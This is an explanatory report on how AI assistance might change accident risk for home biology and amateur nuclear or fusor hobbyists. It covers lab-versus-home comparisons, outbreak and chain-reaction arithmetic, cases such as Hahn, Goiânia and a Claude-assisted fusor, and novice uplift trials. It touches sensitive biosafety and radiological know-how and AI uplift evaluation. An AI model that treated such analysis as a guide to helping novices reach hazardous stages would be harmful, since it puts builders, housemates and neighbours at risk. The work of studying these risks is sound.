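A home differs from a licensed laboratory in ways that pull the risk in opposite directions:

| | Licensed laboratory | Typical home |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Cabinets, controlled airflow, surfaces that are easy to clean | An open table, often in a shared room |
| Training | Supervised practice before people work alone | Videos, papers, forums and chatbots |
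| Waste | Staff sterilise it before disposal | Household bin and drain |
| Vaccination | Available to staff for some of the organisms they handle | Whatever the person happens to have had |
| Reporting | A safety officer, often a doctor, sometimes a legal duty | Nobody to tell |
| People nearby | Other staff and students | Children, flatmates, neighbours |
| Organisms | Often pathogens | Usually harmless strains, yeast or plants |

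The factors in every row except the last make the same work more dangerous at home. Containment may matter most. Tran and colleagues found that exposures in the 2024 reports often happened while staff were examining culture plates on an open bench, unaware that the plates held an organism that should be handled in a biosafety cabinet. If trained hospital technicians make this mistake, an amateur who grows whatever he has swabbed from a drain will make it too, and he has no cabinet to move the plate to.

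The lack of vaccines and safety equipment matters less in home laboratories than it would elsewhere, because they mainly protect against very dangerous organisms, which hardly anyone handles at home. Manheim and Lewis cite a review of the US biological weapons programme that found 423 accidental infections between 1943 and 1969, a period that began before modern safety equipment and vaccines were in routine use. These infections show how often skilled staff fall ill when they handle such organisms with little protection.

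A licensed laboratory can also limit the damage after an accident. In 2009 a researcher at the University of Chicago died of plague he had caught at work. According to Tran and colleagues' nine-year study, 92 people then received preventive antibiotics: 30 from the laboratory, one from his household and 61 other close contacts. This was possible because the university knew what was in the laboratory and who had been near it, which a hobbyist's doctor would not know.

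Some of CDC's advice to students makes little sense in a house. It tells them to leave phones, food and drink outside the laboratory and never to take a lab coat home. An amateur working at home has nowhere else to leave his phone, and if he is following a chatbot's instructions, he will handle it repeatedly while he works. Someone following a video would do the same, so AI adds to the risk of contaminating the phone only if it leads people to consult the screen more often.

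The last row of the table can outweigh all the others. Suppose an amateur is ten times as likely as a licensed worker to get infected while handling a pathogen, but only one amateur in a hundred ever handles one. The average amateur's risk is then 10 × 1/100, or a tenth of the licensed worker's. Both numbers are invented, but the average amateur's risk would still be lower if they changed a good deal. Rates from licensed laboratories probably overstate the risk for amateurs as a whole, but understate it, perhaps badly, for the few who grow something that can infect them.

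AI could raise the average risk without making anyone more accident-prone. By the same arithmetic, if it led one more amateur in every hundred to work with a pathogen, the average risk would double.

### How far an accident spreads

Most accidents infect only the person who had them, but a few have done enormous damage. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 80% led to cases in the community and 41% to deaths. Those percentages are a poor guide to the next leak, because leaks that infect nobody are rarely noticed and so are rarely listed.

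Two of the worst accidents were releases from industrial plants. In 1979, a military plant at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union released anthrax into the air, killing 66 people by the official count. At Lanzhou, bacteria drifted out of a factory and infected more than 10,000 people. In both cases, the victims caught the disease from the plant rather than from one another. Nobody grows bacteria on that scale at home, so an accident in a home laboratory could reach large numbers of people only if the organism spread from person to person.

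In 1977, an influenza strain reappeared in China and the Soviet Union after about twenty years' absence and spread around the world. Its genes were so close to those of strains from about 1950 that somebody had almost certainly kept it in a freezer. Researchers still disagree about whether it escaped from a laboratory or came from a trial of a vaccine whose virus had not been weakened enough. It infected millions of people, but most cases were mild because many older people had been exposed to the strain before.

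Whether an infection spreads like this depends mainly on how many people each case infects on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number and write it R. (It has nothing to do with the R that stood for total harm in the earlier formula.) If R is below 1, each generation of cases tends to be smaller than the one before, and the average size of the whole outbreak, including the first case, is

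1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If each case infects an average of R other people, an outbreak that starts with one person averages two cases in total at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. Above R = 1, the calculated total has no limit, and an outbreak can keep going until immunity or control measures stop it. It can also die out early if, by chance, the first few people infect no one.

To find the chance of that, let x be the probability that a chain starting from one case dies out. If the first person infects n others, the chain ends only if all n of their chains end, which has probability xⁿ when they are independent. Averaging over the possible values of n gives an equation for x. If everyone is equally infectious, n follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random events at a steady rate, and

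x = e^(−R(1−x))

With R = 1.5 the solution is x ≈ 0.42, so one introduction starts a lasting outbreak about 58% of the time.

People are not equally infectious, however. For many diseases a few people cause most of the infections and the rest infect nobody. Epidemiologists usually describe this with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter, k, that gets smaller as transmission becomes more uneven. The equation becomes

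x = (1 + R(1−x)/k)^(−k)

With R still at 1.5 and k = 0.1, x rises to about 0.93, and the chance of a lasting outbreak drops to about 7%. About three-quarters of cases now infect nobody, compared with 22% before, so most chains end with the first person. Even at R = 3, the chance of a lasting outbreak is only about 16%, compared with 94% if everyone were equally infectious.

Three accidents with the original SARS virus fit this pattern. Blacksell and colleagues list a laboratory infection in Singapore in 2003 that exposed 84 people, one in Taiwan the same year that exposed 74, and one in Beijing in 2004 that exposed 747. No one else was infected in the Singapore and Taiwan accidents. The Beijing accident led to 11 cases, and the mother of one of the researchers died. Health officials were on high alert for SARS at the time and isolated people quickly, so luck only partly explains why two of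 the three infections did not spread.

A home accident might begin with more than one case. If someone infects himself and four housemates before anyone notices, any of the five could start a lasting outbreak. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, the probability of a lasting outbreak is about 30% with five independent cases, compared with 7% for a single case.

These formulas show why S, the average harm per accident, describes a typical accident poorly. Suppose 999 of 1,000 home infections involve organisms at R = 0.5, and one involves an organism at R = 1.5 and k = 0.1. The 999 would produce about 2,000 cases in total. The other would have a 93% chance of dying out, but if a lasting outbreak infected 100,000 people, it would add almost 7,000 cases to the expected total. That one accident would then account for more than three-quarters of the expected cases, but anyone who looked at the record would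 most likely see 1,000 small accidents and conclude that the hobby was fairly safe.

AI help for even one beginner working with a pathogen that spreads easily between people could therefore matter more than help for many beginners growing gut bacteria. The teaching-laboratory outbreaks are no guide to that risk, because *Salmonella* mostly stays within the household.

The model leaves out control measures, which is a serious omission for a licensed laboratory but less so for a home one. Health officials can stop an outbreak with R above 1 if they catch it early. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues cite simulations by Merler and colleagues in which an influenza virus's escape from a laboratory went undetected 5% to 15% of the time, depending on how easily the virus spread and how many people showed symptoms. An accident in a home laboratory would probably go undetected more often.

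## What can an amateur do with radioactive material?

An outbreak grows when each case causes more than one new case. The only nuclear process that grows in this way is a chain reaction, and no amateur appears to have started one that could sustain itself. The harm from other home experiments depends on how much radioactive material a person can collect, or on the voltage of the equipment. News reports tend to call all of it "nuclear", a word that covers at least four different things:

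| What people call "nuclear" | What limits it | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| A chain reaction or explosion | Fissile material, which states guard | None on record from amateurs |
| Contamination from collected items | The tiny amount of radioactivity in each item | Dust in a house and an expensive clean-up |
| Exposure to an orphan source, a strong source that someone has lost, stolen or abandoned | The strength of the source and the chance of coming across one | Burns, radiation sickness, death |
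| A hobby fusion device | Skill with high voltage and vacuum equipment | Electric shock, X-rays |

### Chain reactions

In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of those split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split directly causes. One split then leads to an average of kⁿ splits in the nth generation. If k is below 1, the chain dies out after an average total of 1 / (1 − k) splits, by the same sum as for an outbreak. The value of k is 1 in a reactor running steadily and briefly well above 1 in a bomb.

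The value of k depends on how many neutrons hit another fissile nucleus before they escape or something else absorbs them. In a small lump, almost all of them escape. Also, only about 0.7% of the atoms in ordinary uranium are readily fissile. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942 under Enrico Fermi, needed roughly 50 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide to reach k = 1. For an amateur's collection, k would be very close to zero. Even if k were as high as 0.01, each initial split would lead to an average total of only about 1.01 splits, including the first.

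The alternative is kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Attempts to smuggle such material are deliberate crimes, not accidents, but they show how scarce it is. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams. A few involved kilograms, the latest in 1994. Even a hobbyist who understood reactor physics perfectly would not have the material.

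### David Hahn's shed

The most famous amateur was David Hahn, a 17-year-old Boy Scout in Michigan who set out in 1994 to build a breeder reactor in a shed behind his mother's house. A breeder reactor makes more fissile fuel than it consumes. Hahn gathered small amounts of radioactive material, mostly from consumer goods. He never reached the critical mass needed for a self-sustaining reaction, according to Snopes, a fact-checking site whose account relies largely on Ken Silverstein's 1998 profile of Hahn in *Harper's*.

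Hahn made a crude neutron source, a device in which radiation from one material knocks neutrons out of another at a rate that depends on the ingredients. Some of those neutrons may have changed a few nearby atoms, as he believed. He said that the radiation level rose over several weeks and that his Geiger counter eventually detected it five doors away.

Hahn is the only source for that part of the story. ChemEd X's *The Radioactive Boy Scout*, a notice of the profile on a site for chemistry teachers, calls the account hard to believe. The reading from five doors away is certainly a problem, because radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance. At 50 metres, a counter would register 1/2,500 of what it registered at one metre, even with no walls in between. Radioactive dust on his clothes or the counter would explain the reading more simply, though nobody can check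 that now.

In August 1994 police answered a call about someone stealing tyres, searched Hahn's car and found a locked toolbox that he warned them was radioactive. They feared it was an atomic bomb, and the discovery triggered the federal plan for radiological emergencies. The following June, workers in protective suits cut up the contaminated shed, packed it into 39 barrels and sent them to a low-level waste site in Utah. The cleanup took three days and cost about $60,000.

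By then some of the material had gone out with the household rubbish. Snopes says Hahn's mother had removed the most radioactive items because she was afraid of losing her home. Scientific American's *Book Review*, citing Silverstein's later book, says his father and stepmother removed them. On either account, an untrained relative handled them, and they ended up in a landfill that nobody was monitoring for radioactive material.

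It is also unclear whether the radiation harmed Hahn. In 2007 he told the FBI that he had radiation poisoning, but his father said that later check-ups at a veterans' hospital had found no lingering effects. Hahn died in 2016, aged 39, and his father said the cause was alcohol poisoning. A check-up could not have shown whether radiation exposure in the shed had raised his risk of cancer, because a tumour caused by radiation looks like any other.

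Hahn learned much of what he knew by post. He wrote to industry bodies and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, posing as a science teacher, and Ars Technica's *This fall, the “Radioactive Boy Scout” died at age 39* reports that a top NRC official wrote back. LightSail's *The Radioactive Boy Scout*, a description of Silverstein's book, calls the commission his "number one source of information". A teenager could therefore get expert answers about nuclear physics before most homes had the internet. An LLM would have been much faster, but writing letters also gave experts a chance to question why a schoolteacher wanted this information, although apparently none of them was suspicious enough to stop him.

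### A kitchen in Sweden and a shelf in Sydney

Richard Handl, a 31-year-old in Ängelholm, Sweden, worked on building a nuclear reactor in his kitchen for about six months and blogged about it, according to The Local's *Swede held for building nuclear reactor in his kitchen* (2011). Police came only after he asked the authorities whether it was legal to build a reactor at home. In The Local's *Swede speaks out about kitchen nuclear reactor*, he says he did it "just for fun".

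One amateur had radium, americium and uranium in his flat, according to The Independent, and wanted to see whether he could split atoms there. About seven nuclei split spontaneously every second in a kilogram of ordinary uranium. A chain reaction, in which those splits cause more splits, is hard to achieve, and his materials could not have produced one. He could, however, have contaminated his kitchen and swallowed radioactive material with his food.

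Emmanuel Lidden, of Sydney, wanted a sample of every element in the periodic table and was not trying to build anything. Between December 2022 and May 2023, he imported plutonium, depleted uranium, thorium, radium and lutetium without permits. Chemistry World reports that he ordered them openly and displayed them on a bedroom shelf in his parents' flat.

Officials stopped a parcel in May 2023, opened an investigation in July and searched the flat on 17 August. They closed the whole street and evacuated homes. Lidden's lawyer called this a "massive over-reaction" to quantities so small that they were safe to eat. He was paid to represent Lidden, and plutonium does more damage in the lungs than in the gut, so an amount that is safe to eat could still be dangerous to inhale. But the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Sydney man sentenced for importing nuclear material without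 permit* also describes the plutonium as a small quantity, and the authorities had waited three months since stopping the parcel. This makes it hard to believe that the danger was urgent enough to require evacuating the street.

The judge found that the defendant had mental health problems and meant no harm. The Australian Border Force's *Warning to consumers to check import regulations* (2025) reports a non-conviction order with good-behaviour bonds of 18 and 24 months, and AAP's *'Ridiculous' probe into science fan's plutonium import* also says that the judge spared him a conviction. The safeguards office calls the case the first conviction under Australia's non-proliferation law, which seems to be a mistake.

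There is no public sign that Lidden used ChatGPT, although his purchases began within weeks of its release, and ordering online takes no expertise. Hahn and Handl had no access to chatbots. Nobody else reported an injury in any of the three cases. The measurable consequences were the clean-up in Michigan and the disruption in Sydney.

### How weak is household material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a threshold for each radioactive substance, above which a source could kill or permanently injure people if nobody controlled it. The unit is the becquerel (Bq), one radioactive decay per second. For americium-241, the substance in many household smoke detectors, the threshold is 0.06 terabecquerels, or 60 billion Bq. A typical detector holds about 37,000 Bq. The number of detectors that add up to one dangerous source is therefore

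(6 × 10¹⁰) / (3.7 × 10⁴) ≈ 1.6 million

At $10 each they would cost $16 million, which puts them some way beyond a hobby budget.

According to ChemEd X, Hahn collected about a hundred smoke detectors. At 37,000 Bq each, their americium came to about 1/16,000 of the threshold, yet cleaning up his shed cost $60,000. This is partly because Hahn had other radioactive materials too, but mainly because the threshold is based on the danger of severe injury. Much smaller amounts can raise someone's cancer risk if inhaled, or make a room unfit to live in until it is cleaned.

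Americium mostly gives off alpha particles, which skin stops, so a working detector on the ceiling harms nobody. The danger begins when someone breaks the material out of its housing and it becomes dust. Waiting will not solve the problem either. Half of any quantity of americium-241 decays in about 432 years, so the fraction left after t years is

2^(−t/432)

After 30 years, 95% remains. A hobbyist who contaminates a floor leaves it to whoever buys the house.

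### Goiânia and other orphan sources

Strong radioactive sources exist outside nuclear plants, mainly in medicine and industry, and they can injure people who have no interest in science. In September 1987, two men in Goiânia, Brazil, took part of a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic to sell as scrap. They broke open the capsule of radioactive powder inside it. A scrap dealer who bought the pieces noticed that the powder glowed blue in the dark, took it indoors and gave some to relatives and friends.

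About two weeks passed before anyone recognised the source as radioactive. The dealer's wife noticed that people around her were falling ill and took what was left of it to a health office by bus. Four people died, including her and a six-year-old girl who had handled the powder while eating. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249. Workers had to demolish several houses.

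The capsule held about 50 terabecquerels of caesium-137, about 500 times the IAEA's threshold of 0.1 terabecquerels, the level at which that substance becomes dangerous. Reaching 500 times the threshold for americium would take the americium from some 800 million smoke detectors.

Nobody needed technical advice to cause the Goiânia accident, and a little knowledge would have prevented it. If the dealer could have photographed the capsule and asked an LLM about it, a competent answer would have been to leave the room and call the authorities. But he might not have asked, because he thought he had found something beautiful, and people seldom seek safety advice about things they don't suspect are dangerous.

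The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database gives some idea of how often radioactive material goes astray. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) says the database lists 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older events. Of the 4,626 incidents, it considers that 3,147 (68%) are unlikely to involve trafficking or malicious use and 359 (nearly 8%) probably do. The intent behind the rest is unclear.

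Most of the incidents have little to do with nuclear fuel or weapons. According to Physics Today, 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, 60% involved other radioactive material, and 26% involved contaminated or other items. Radioactive sources turn up in scrap metal, as the one in Goiânia did, and recyclers sometimes melt them down into new goods.

Thefts and attempted thefts account for 730 incidents. About 400 of these took place during authorised transport, and the material from roughly 240 of those 400 is still missing. Most stolen sources are weak. Of the 20 thefts that states reported for 2024, 18 involved industrial sources in the IAEA's two lowest danger categories, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The other two involved sources strong enough to be dangerous, and the authorities recovered both.

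These counts do not show how often home accidents happen. Reporting is voluntary, only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, and the published figures do not separate amateurs from scrap dealers, hospitals and haulage firms. IAEA (2025) says that most of the innocent incidents in 2024 came from unauthorised disposal, unauthorised shipments or chance discoveries. The database might list an amateur like Lidden under illegal possession, but it cannot include a contaminated kitchen that nobody has discovered.

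### Fusion in the bedroom

In hobby fusion, the radiation comes from a machine rather than from radioactive material. A fusor is a small vacuum chamber in which a strong electric field drives ions of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, towards the centre. Occasionally two ions fuse and release energy, often with a neutron. The device uses far more energy than it produces. Fusion stops as soon as the power goes off, so the reaction cannot run away.

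The neutrons are less of a danger than they sound. Suppose a fusor emits a million per second, a good result for an amateur. At a distance r, they spread over a sphere of area 4πr², so at one metre about 8 pass through each square centimetre per second:

10⁶ / (4π × 100²) ≈ 8

At these energies, each neutron per square centimetre gives a dose of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ sieverts, the unit of radiation dose to a person. An hour beside the machine therefore gives about 12 millionths of a sievert, roughly what people get from natural background radiation in two days.

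The power supply is far more dangerous. Fusors run at tens of thousands of volts, and a shock from the supply can stop the heart. Some parts can stay charged after the builder switches everything off. Electric shock is the most likely way for a fusor to kill someone, so it belongs in an account of the hobby's risks even though it involves neither radiation exposure nor contamination.

High voltage also produces X-rays when electrons hit metal. The highest X-ray energy in kiloelectronvolts equals the voltage in kilovolts, so a device at 60 kilovolts produces X-rays about as penetrating as those from a dental machine. A dental machine fires for a fraction of a second and points away from the dentist, whereas a fusor may run for many minutes while its owner looks in through the window. MIT's *IAP fusor workshop inaugurates Nuclear Maker Space* gives these hazards as the reason such projects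 needed a dedicated, specially equipped room.

In August 2024, Hudhayfa Nazoordeen, a 20-year-old mathematics student at the University of Waterloo, built a nuclear fusor in a shared house in San Francisco and credited Anthropic's Claude. Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* confirms, from a reporter's visit, that the device existed and produced light and noise. Nazoordeen had almost no experience with hardware. Claude declined to help at first, but later gave him detailed guidance on how to build the machine and avoid fatal accidents.

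The Brighter Side of News ran the headline *Student just built a working fusion reactor for less than $2,000*, but the article says that the device had produced no neutrons and so had not achieved fusion. Months later, Nazoordeen ran a 36-hour livestream to show that it now had. Zafar's *Man Allegedly Achieves Nuclear Fusion At Home* puts the cost at $3,000 and reports that an OpenAI model, o1 pro, helped clear up confusion about the electrical wiring. No independent laboratory seems to have confirmed the result.

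It is unclear how much of this was due to AI, because Nazoordeen also had other help. Before he relied on Claude, he had read a website that hobbyists have filled with advice on fusors, and had written to dozens of people who had tried to build one. TechSpot also mentions help from other engineers. He had much more information and help than most amateurs have, and Claude drew on some of it because he gave Claude his correspondence and notes.

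People have also built fusors without AI help. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes Aidan McMillan, who decided to build one at the age of eight and, under adult supervision, had it producing neutrons four years later. Robert Dwyer, the Los Alamos researcher who verified the neutrons, had built a fusor himself as a teenager, which must have been before chatbots. AI may have sped up Nazoordeen's project, since he went from novice to glowing device in a couple of weeks. The two projects are not a fair comparison, because McMillan was a child and only his device has had its neutrons independently verified. But a four-year project gives adults more time to warn the builder about dangers than a two-week one.

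Experienced builders told Nazoordeen that the voltage or the X-rays could kill him, and he told Core Memory that the danger was part of the attraction. He may be unusual, but accurate safety information does not deter someone like him, though it could still help him survive.

### What AI changes

Nobody appears to have published a trial of AI help in radiological work. The San Francisco fusor still seems to be the best-documented case of an amateur using an LLM for anything nuclear, but one case with no comparison cannot show whether the LLM made a difference. A safe trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could give novices a disconnected high-voltage device, ask them to find the hazards and plan a test, and compare those who had an LLM with those who had only the internet.

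The argument that material is the only barrier works well for chain reactions. Without fissile material, k stays near zero however good the advice is. In the earlier risk formula, h, the chance of reaching a hazardous stage, is practically zero for an amateur attempting a chain reaction, and it remains practically zero when multiplied by any plausible effect of AI.

The argument is weaker for contamination, because gathering weakly radioactive material is partly a problem of information. Hahn had to find out which ordinary objects contained traces and what to do with them. An LLM could shorten that search, to the extent that its developer's filters on nuclear questions allow. It could also lead to attempts by people who would never have written to a regulator. But search engines had already made the task much easier than it was in 1994, so an LLM probably adds little. The material would also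 still be weak, which limits S, the harm per accident, to far below the level of Goiânia.

The argument hardly applies to fusors. A high-voltage supply and a vacuum chamber can make X-rays without radioactive material. The main barriers are money, patience and skill, and an LLM might supply the skill. Its mistakes are also more dangerous here. While preparing a trial with laboratory beginners, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that a version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told volunteers to press a red button on laboratory machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to a text-based reasoning model. Looking for a nonexistent button wastes a minute at a laboratory bench, but a beginner who does so on a live high-voltage supply could get hurt.

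No one has counted fusor builders or their injuries, so any estimate of AI's effect has to start from invented numbers. Suppose 500 people a year try to build one and one in a thousand dies. If AI brought in another 500 who were just as careful, it would add one death every two years. If the newcomers were twice as likely to die, it would add one a year. Each accident would hurt the builder and perhaps a housemate, while a bad biological accident could infect strangers in another city.

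AI could therefore plausibly increase the number of contaminated rooms and electrical injuries without making the worst nuclear outcomes possible for amateurs. It could also change how authorities find out about accidents. Police came to Handl's kitchen because he had asked a government agency whether his reactor was legal. Today he might well ask a chatbot instead. A correct answer in the first week could stop him before he had collected much material, but if the answer were wrong or he ignored it, the agency would not find out about him.

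## Does AI get a beginner further at the bench than the internet does?

The AI models of mid-2025 probably get a beginner a little further than the internet does, on average. In the largest biology trial, people with LLMs got through more of the early steps but were no more likely to finish the whole task. Early steps matter a good deal for accidents because a hobbyist can catch an infection from a culture he never turns into anything useful. In the earlier risk formula, progress through these steps affects h, the chance of reaching a hazardous stage.

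### 153 novices, eight weeks

Hong and colleagues ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for Active Site, a research non-profit. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all. There were 77 people in the LLM group and 76 in the internet-only group. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from fields related to biology. Those who took a reasoning test scored about 115, compared with a population mean of 100.

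Participants had five tasks: pipette tiny volumes accurately, keep human cells alive and growing over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA into a given design (molecular cloning), use cells to produce a virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks because together they model the process of making a virus from a genetic sequence. They used unrelated materials for the different tasks so that nobody could make anything dangerous by completing them.

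Participants were given a goal, a full laboratory and an inventory that included things they did not need, but no protocol. They had to work out the rest themselves and could try each task as often as they liked. Before random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use LLMs, including those later assigned to work without them.

The trial was well protected against bias. The researchers registered their main outcome before it began, so they could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone judged them. After the sessions ended, the researchers cut the passing mark for virus production to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve, but they did not yet know who had been in which group.

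The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, paid for part of the study. Those developers might welcome a finding that their products give novices little help with virology. Hong and colleagues say funders commented on the design but had no authority over it.

### Results by task

The two groups did about equally well on the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If LLMs made no difference, the LLM group would do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

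| Task | LLMs and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

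The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no difference. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, with P = 0.059. Chance alone would give the LLM group a lead at least that large about 6% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The test counted only differences in the LLMs' favour, and testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double the P value.

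Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 80% against 63%, and P fell to 0.025. Excluding people for what they did after random assignment can bias the comparison, for instance if LLMs kept weak participants from quitting. There is little sign of that here, since 64 people in each group attended enough sessions to be included. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons without adjusting for the number, so one P value below 0.05 is not very surprising.

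People with LLMs also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (interval one to eleven days), and they typically needed three attempts, while the others needed four. At home, faster success could lower the risk of an accident, because fewer failures mean fewer spoiled cultures to handle and throw away. It could also raise the risk, because someone who masters one stage sooner can start the next one sooner.

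Hong and colleagues expected LLMs to help most with cloning. They planned the trial on the assumption that 58.5% of internet users and 85.5% of LLM users would succeed at it, but the LLM group did slightly worse than the internet group. LLM users made their first request for materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the right ones.

A few people seem to have been good at everything. If success at cloning and success at virus production were unrelated, the expected number of people who managed both would be

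76 × 0.184 × 0.118 ≈ 1.7 in the internet group

77 × 0.156 × 0.182 ≈ 2.2 in the LLM group

Five people in one group and four in the other finished the whole core sequence, so at least that many were able to. With so few able people in the trial, chance differences in how they were split between the groups could easily decide which group did better.

Reasoning scores predicted whether people succeeded at cell culture, but how much they used the LLMs did not, even though use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask questions, so the lack of a link between use and success does not prove that the questions were useless.

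### What 1.42 means

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that LLMs multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, provided that the model and its starting assumptions are sound. For a new task at which 12% of internet users would succeed, the rate for virus production, the central estimate of the success rate with LLMs is 17%. The interval runs from 9%, which would mean that LLMs hinder users, to 31%. Under the model, the probability that LLMs help at all is 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that they make no difference or lower the success rate.

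The upper end of the interval is more useful than the middle for judging risk. It suggests that these AI models did not triple what these beginners could do at a typical task. For the core sequence as a whole, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The near tie on the main outcome tells us less, because the trial had little power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues put it at about 36% for a doubling of the odds. Odds are successes divided by failures, so in the internet group they were 5/71, or about 0.07. Doubled odds would be about 0.14, which corresponds to a success rate of

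0.14 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 12%

That would be nine or ten people out of 77. But with five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13 to pass the researchers' chosen statistical test. The study would therefore have missed a real doubling about two times in three. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

The researchers expected 18.8% of internet users and 40.4% of LLM users to finish the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected 12% and 27%. All of them underestimated how hard the work was. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting doubled odds from a starting rate of 6.6%.

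Hong and colleagues therefore looked at how far people got. They divided the four main tasks, leaving out pipetting, into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in cloning, a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group reached it. If the steps were independent coin tosses, a result that lopsided would turn up about once in 180,000 tries. Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17 steps, perhaps from a shorter list.

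However, the 21 leads are not independent. Nobody reaches the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead at every later step. The leads count as perhaps four separate results, one for each task, and even those come from the same 153 people. When the researchers allowed for the order of the steps, the probability that LLM users really got further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is fair evidence of a real effect, but much weaker than 21 leads out of 22 would suggest.

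Hong and colleagues also set a milestone partway through each task, and ten people in each group reached the one for virus production. That looks inconsistent with the 21 steps, probably because the list of steps used a lower threshold for that task than the milestone did.

The cell culture milestone may be the most relevant to accidents, because a beginner who reaches it has shown that he can keep living material multiplying. In the LLM group 75% reached it, compared with 65% of the internet group, a ratio of 1.17 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.46. The cells carried no disease, and bacteria are much easier to grow, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much AI raises h.

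### What the laboratory supplied

The trial's participants received safety training first, then worked in a stocked biosafety level 2 facility where safety officers supervised them. They did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment. The tasks were separate exercises, so nobody had to use the product of one in the next, and the cloning was simpler than in real life.

The trial left out steps such as working out what equipment a project needs and what a cheaper version would be, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result as a guide to home laboratories. An LLM might be most useful for those steps, in which case the trial understates how much AI helps a hobbyist. But many hobbyists would give up before the first experiment because of cost or bother, with or without an LLM, so AI's help at the bench would hardly matter for them.

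The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters meant to catch dangerous requests. A member of the public who asked about a hazardous organism might well be refused an answer that a participant would have got. The filters would probably make little difference to ordinary work, such as keeping harmless cells alive.

Participants also could not study at home, ask a friend, or continue past the eighth week, as a hobbyist can. A hobbyist with no deadline can fail for a year and still succeed, and the longer he has, the less it matters whether he learned sooner from a chatbot or later from a video. The trial's eight-week limit could therefore exaggerate AI's lasting effect on how many people eventually succeed, though it could also have cut off LLM users who were about to finish.

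### Ten people at Los Alamos

Earlier wet-lab tests were small or short. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was both small and short, but they published each person's results. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and five had only the internet.

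On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. This difference could be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance alone would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time.

The score also depends on what counts as success. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if a chemical analysis detected the product. The analysis did not detect it for one of the three ChatGPT users who finished on the first attempt, so by that standard the first-attempt score was two against one.

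After two attempts, four ChatGPT users and three internet users had completed the steps. The analysis confirmed the product for three of the ChatGPT users and two of the internet users, so the difference is one person on either measure. The text describes only one more success in the internet group on the second attempt, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three. The table of individual results shows that two people in that group finished on the second attempt, so three is the correct total for completing the steps, but the analysis confirmed the product for only one of those two.

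Staff experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, for example by helping to word another prompt, and anyone who reached a dead end got brief guidance before trying again. This suited a pilot meant to find out where people go wrong, but it makes the comparison less clear, because people with an expert nearby have more than the internet to rely on. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against reading too much into how well the internet group did.

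They also argue that studies like theirs should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail what people do, including the number and type of mistakes at each stage. This would help in studying accidents, since a count of handling mistakes would be a better guide to a, the chance of an accident, than any completion rate. But observing ten people closely cannot show how large an effect is, because one participant doing unusually well would change the result.

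### A much larger gain on a computer

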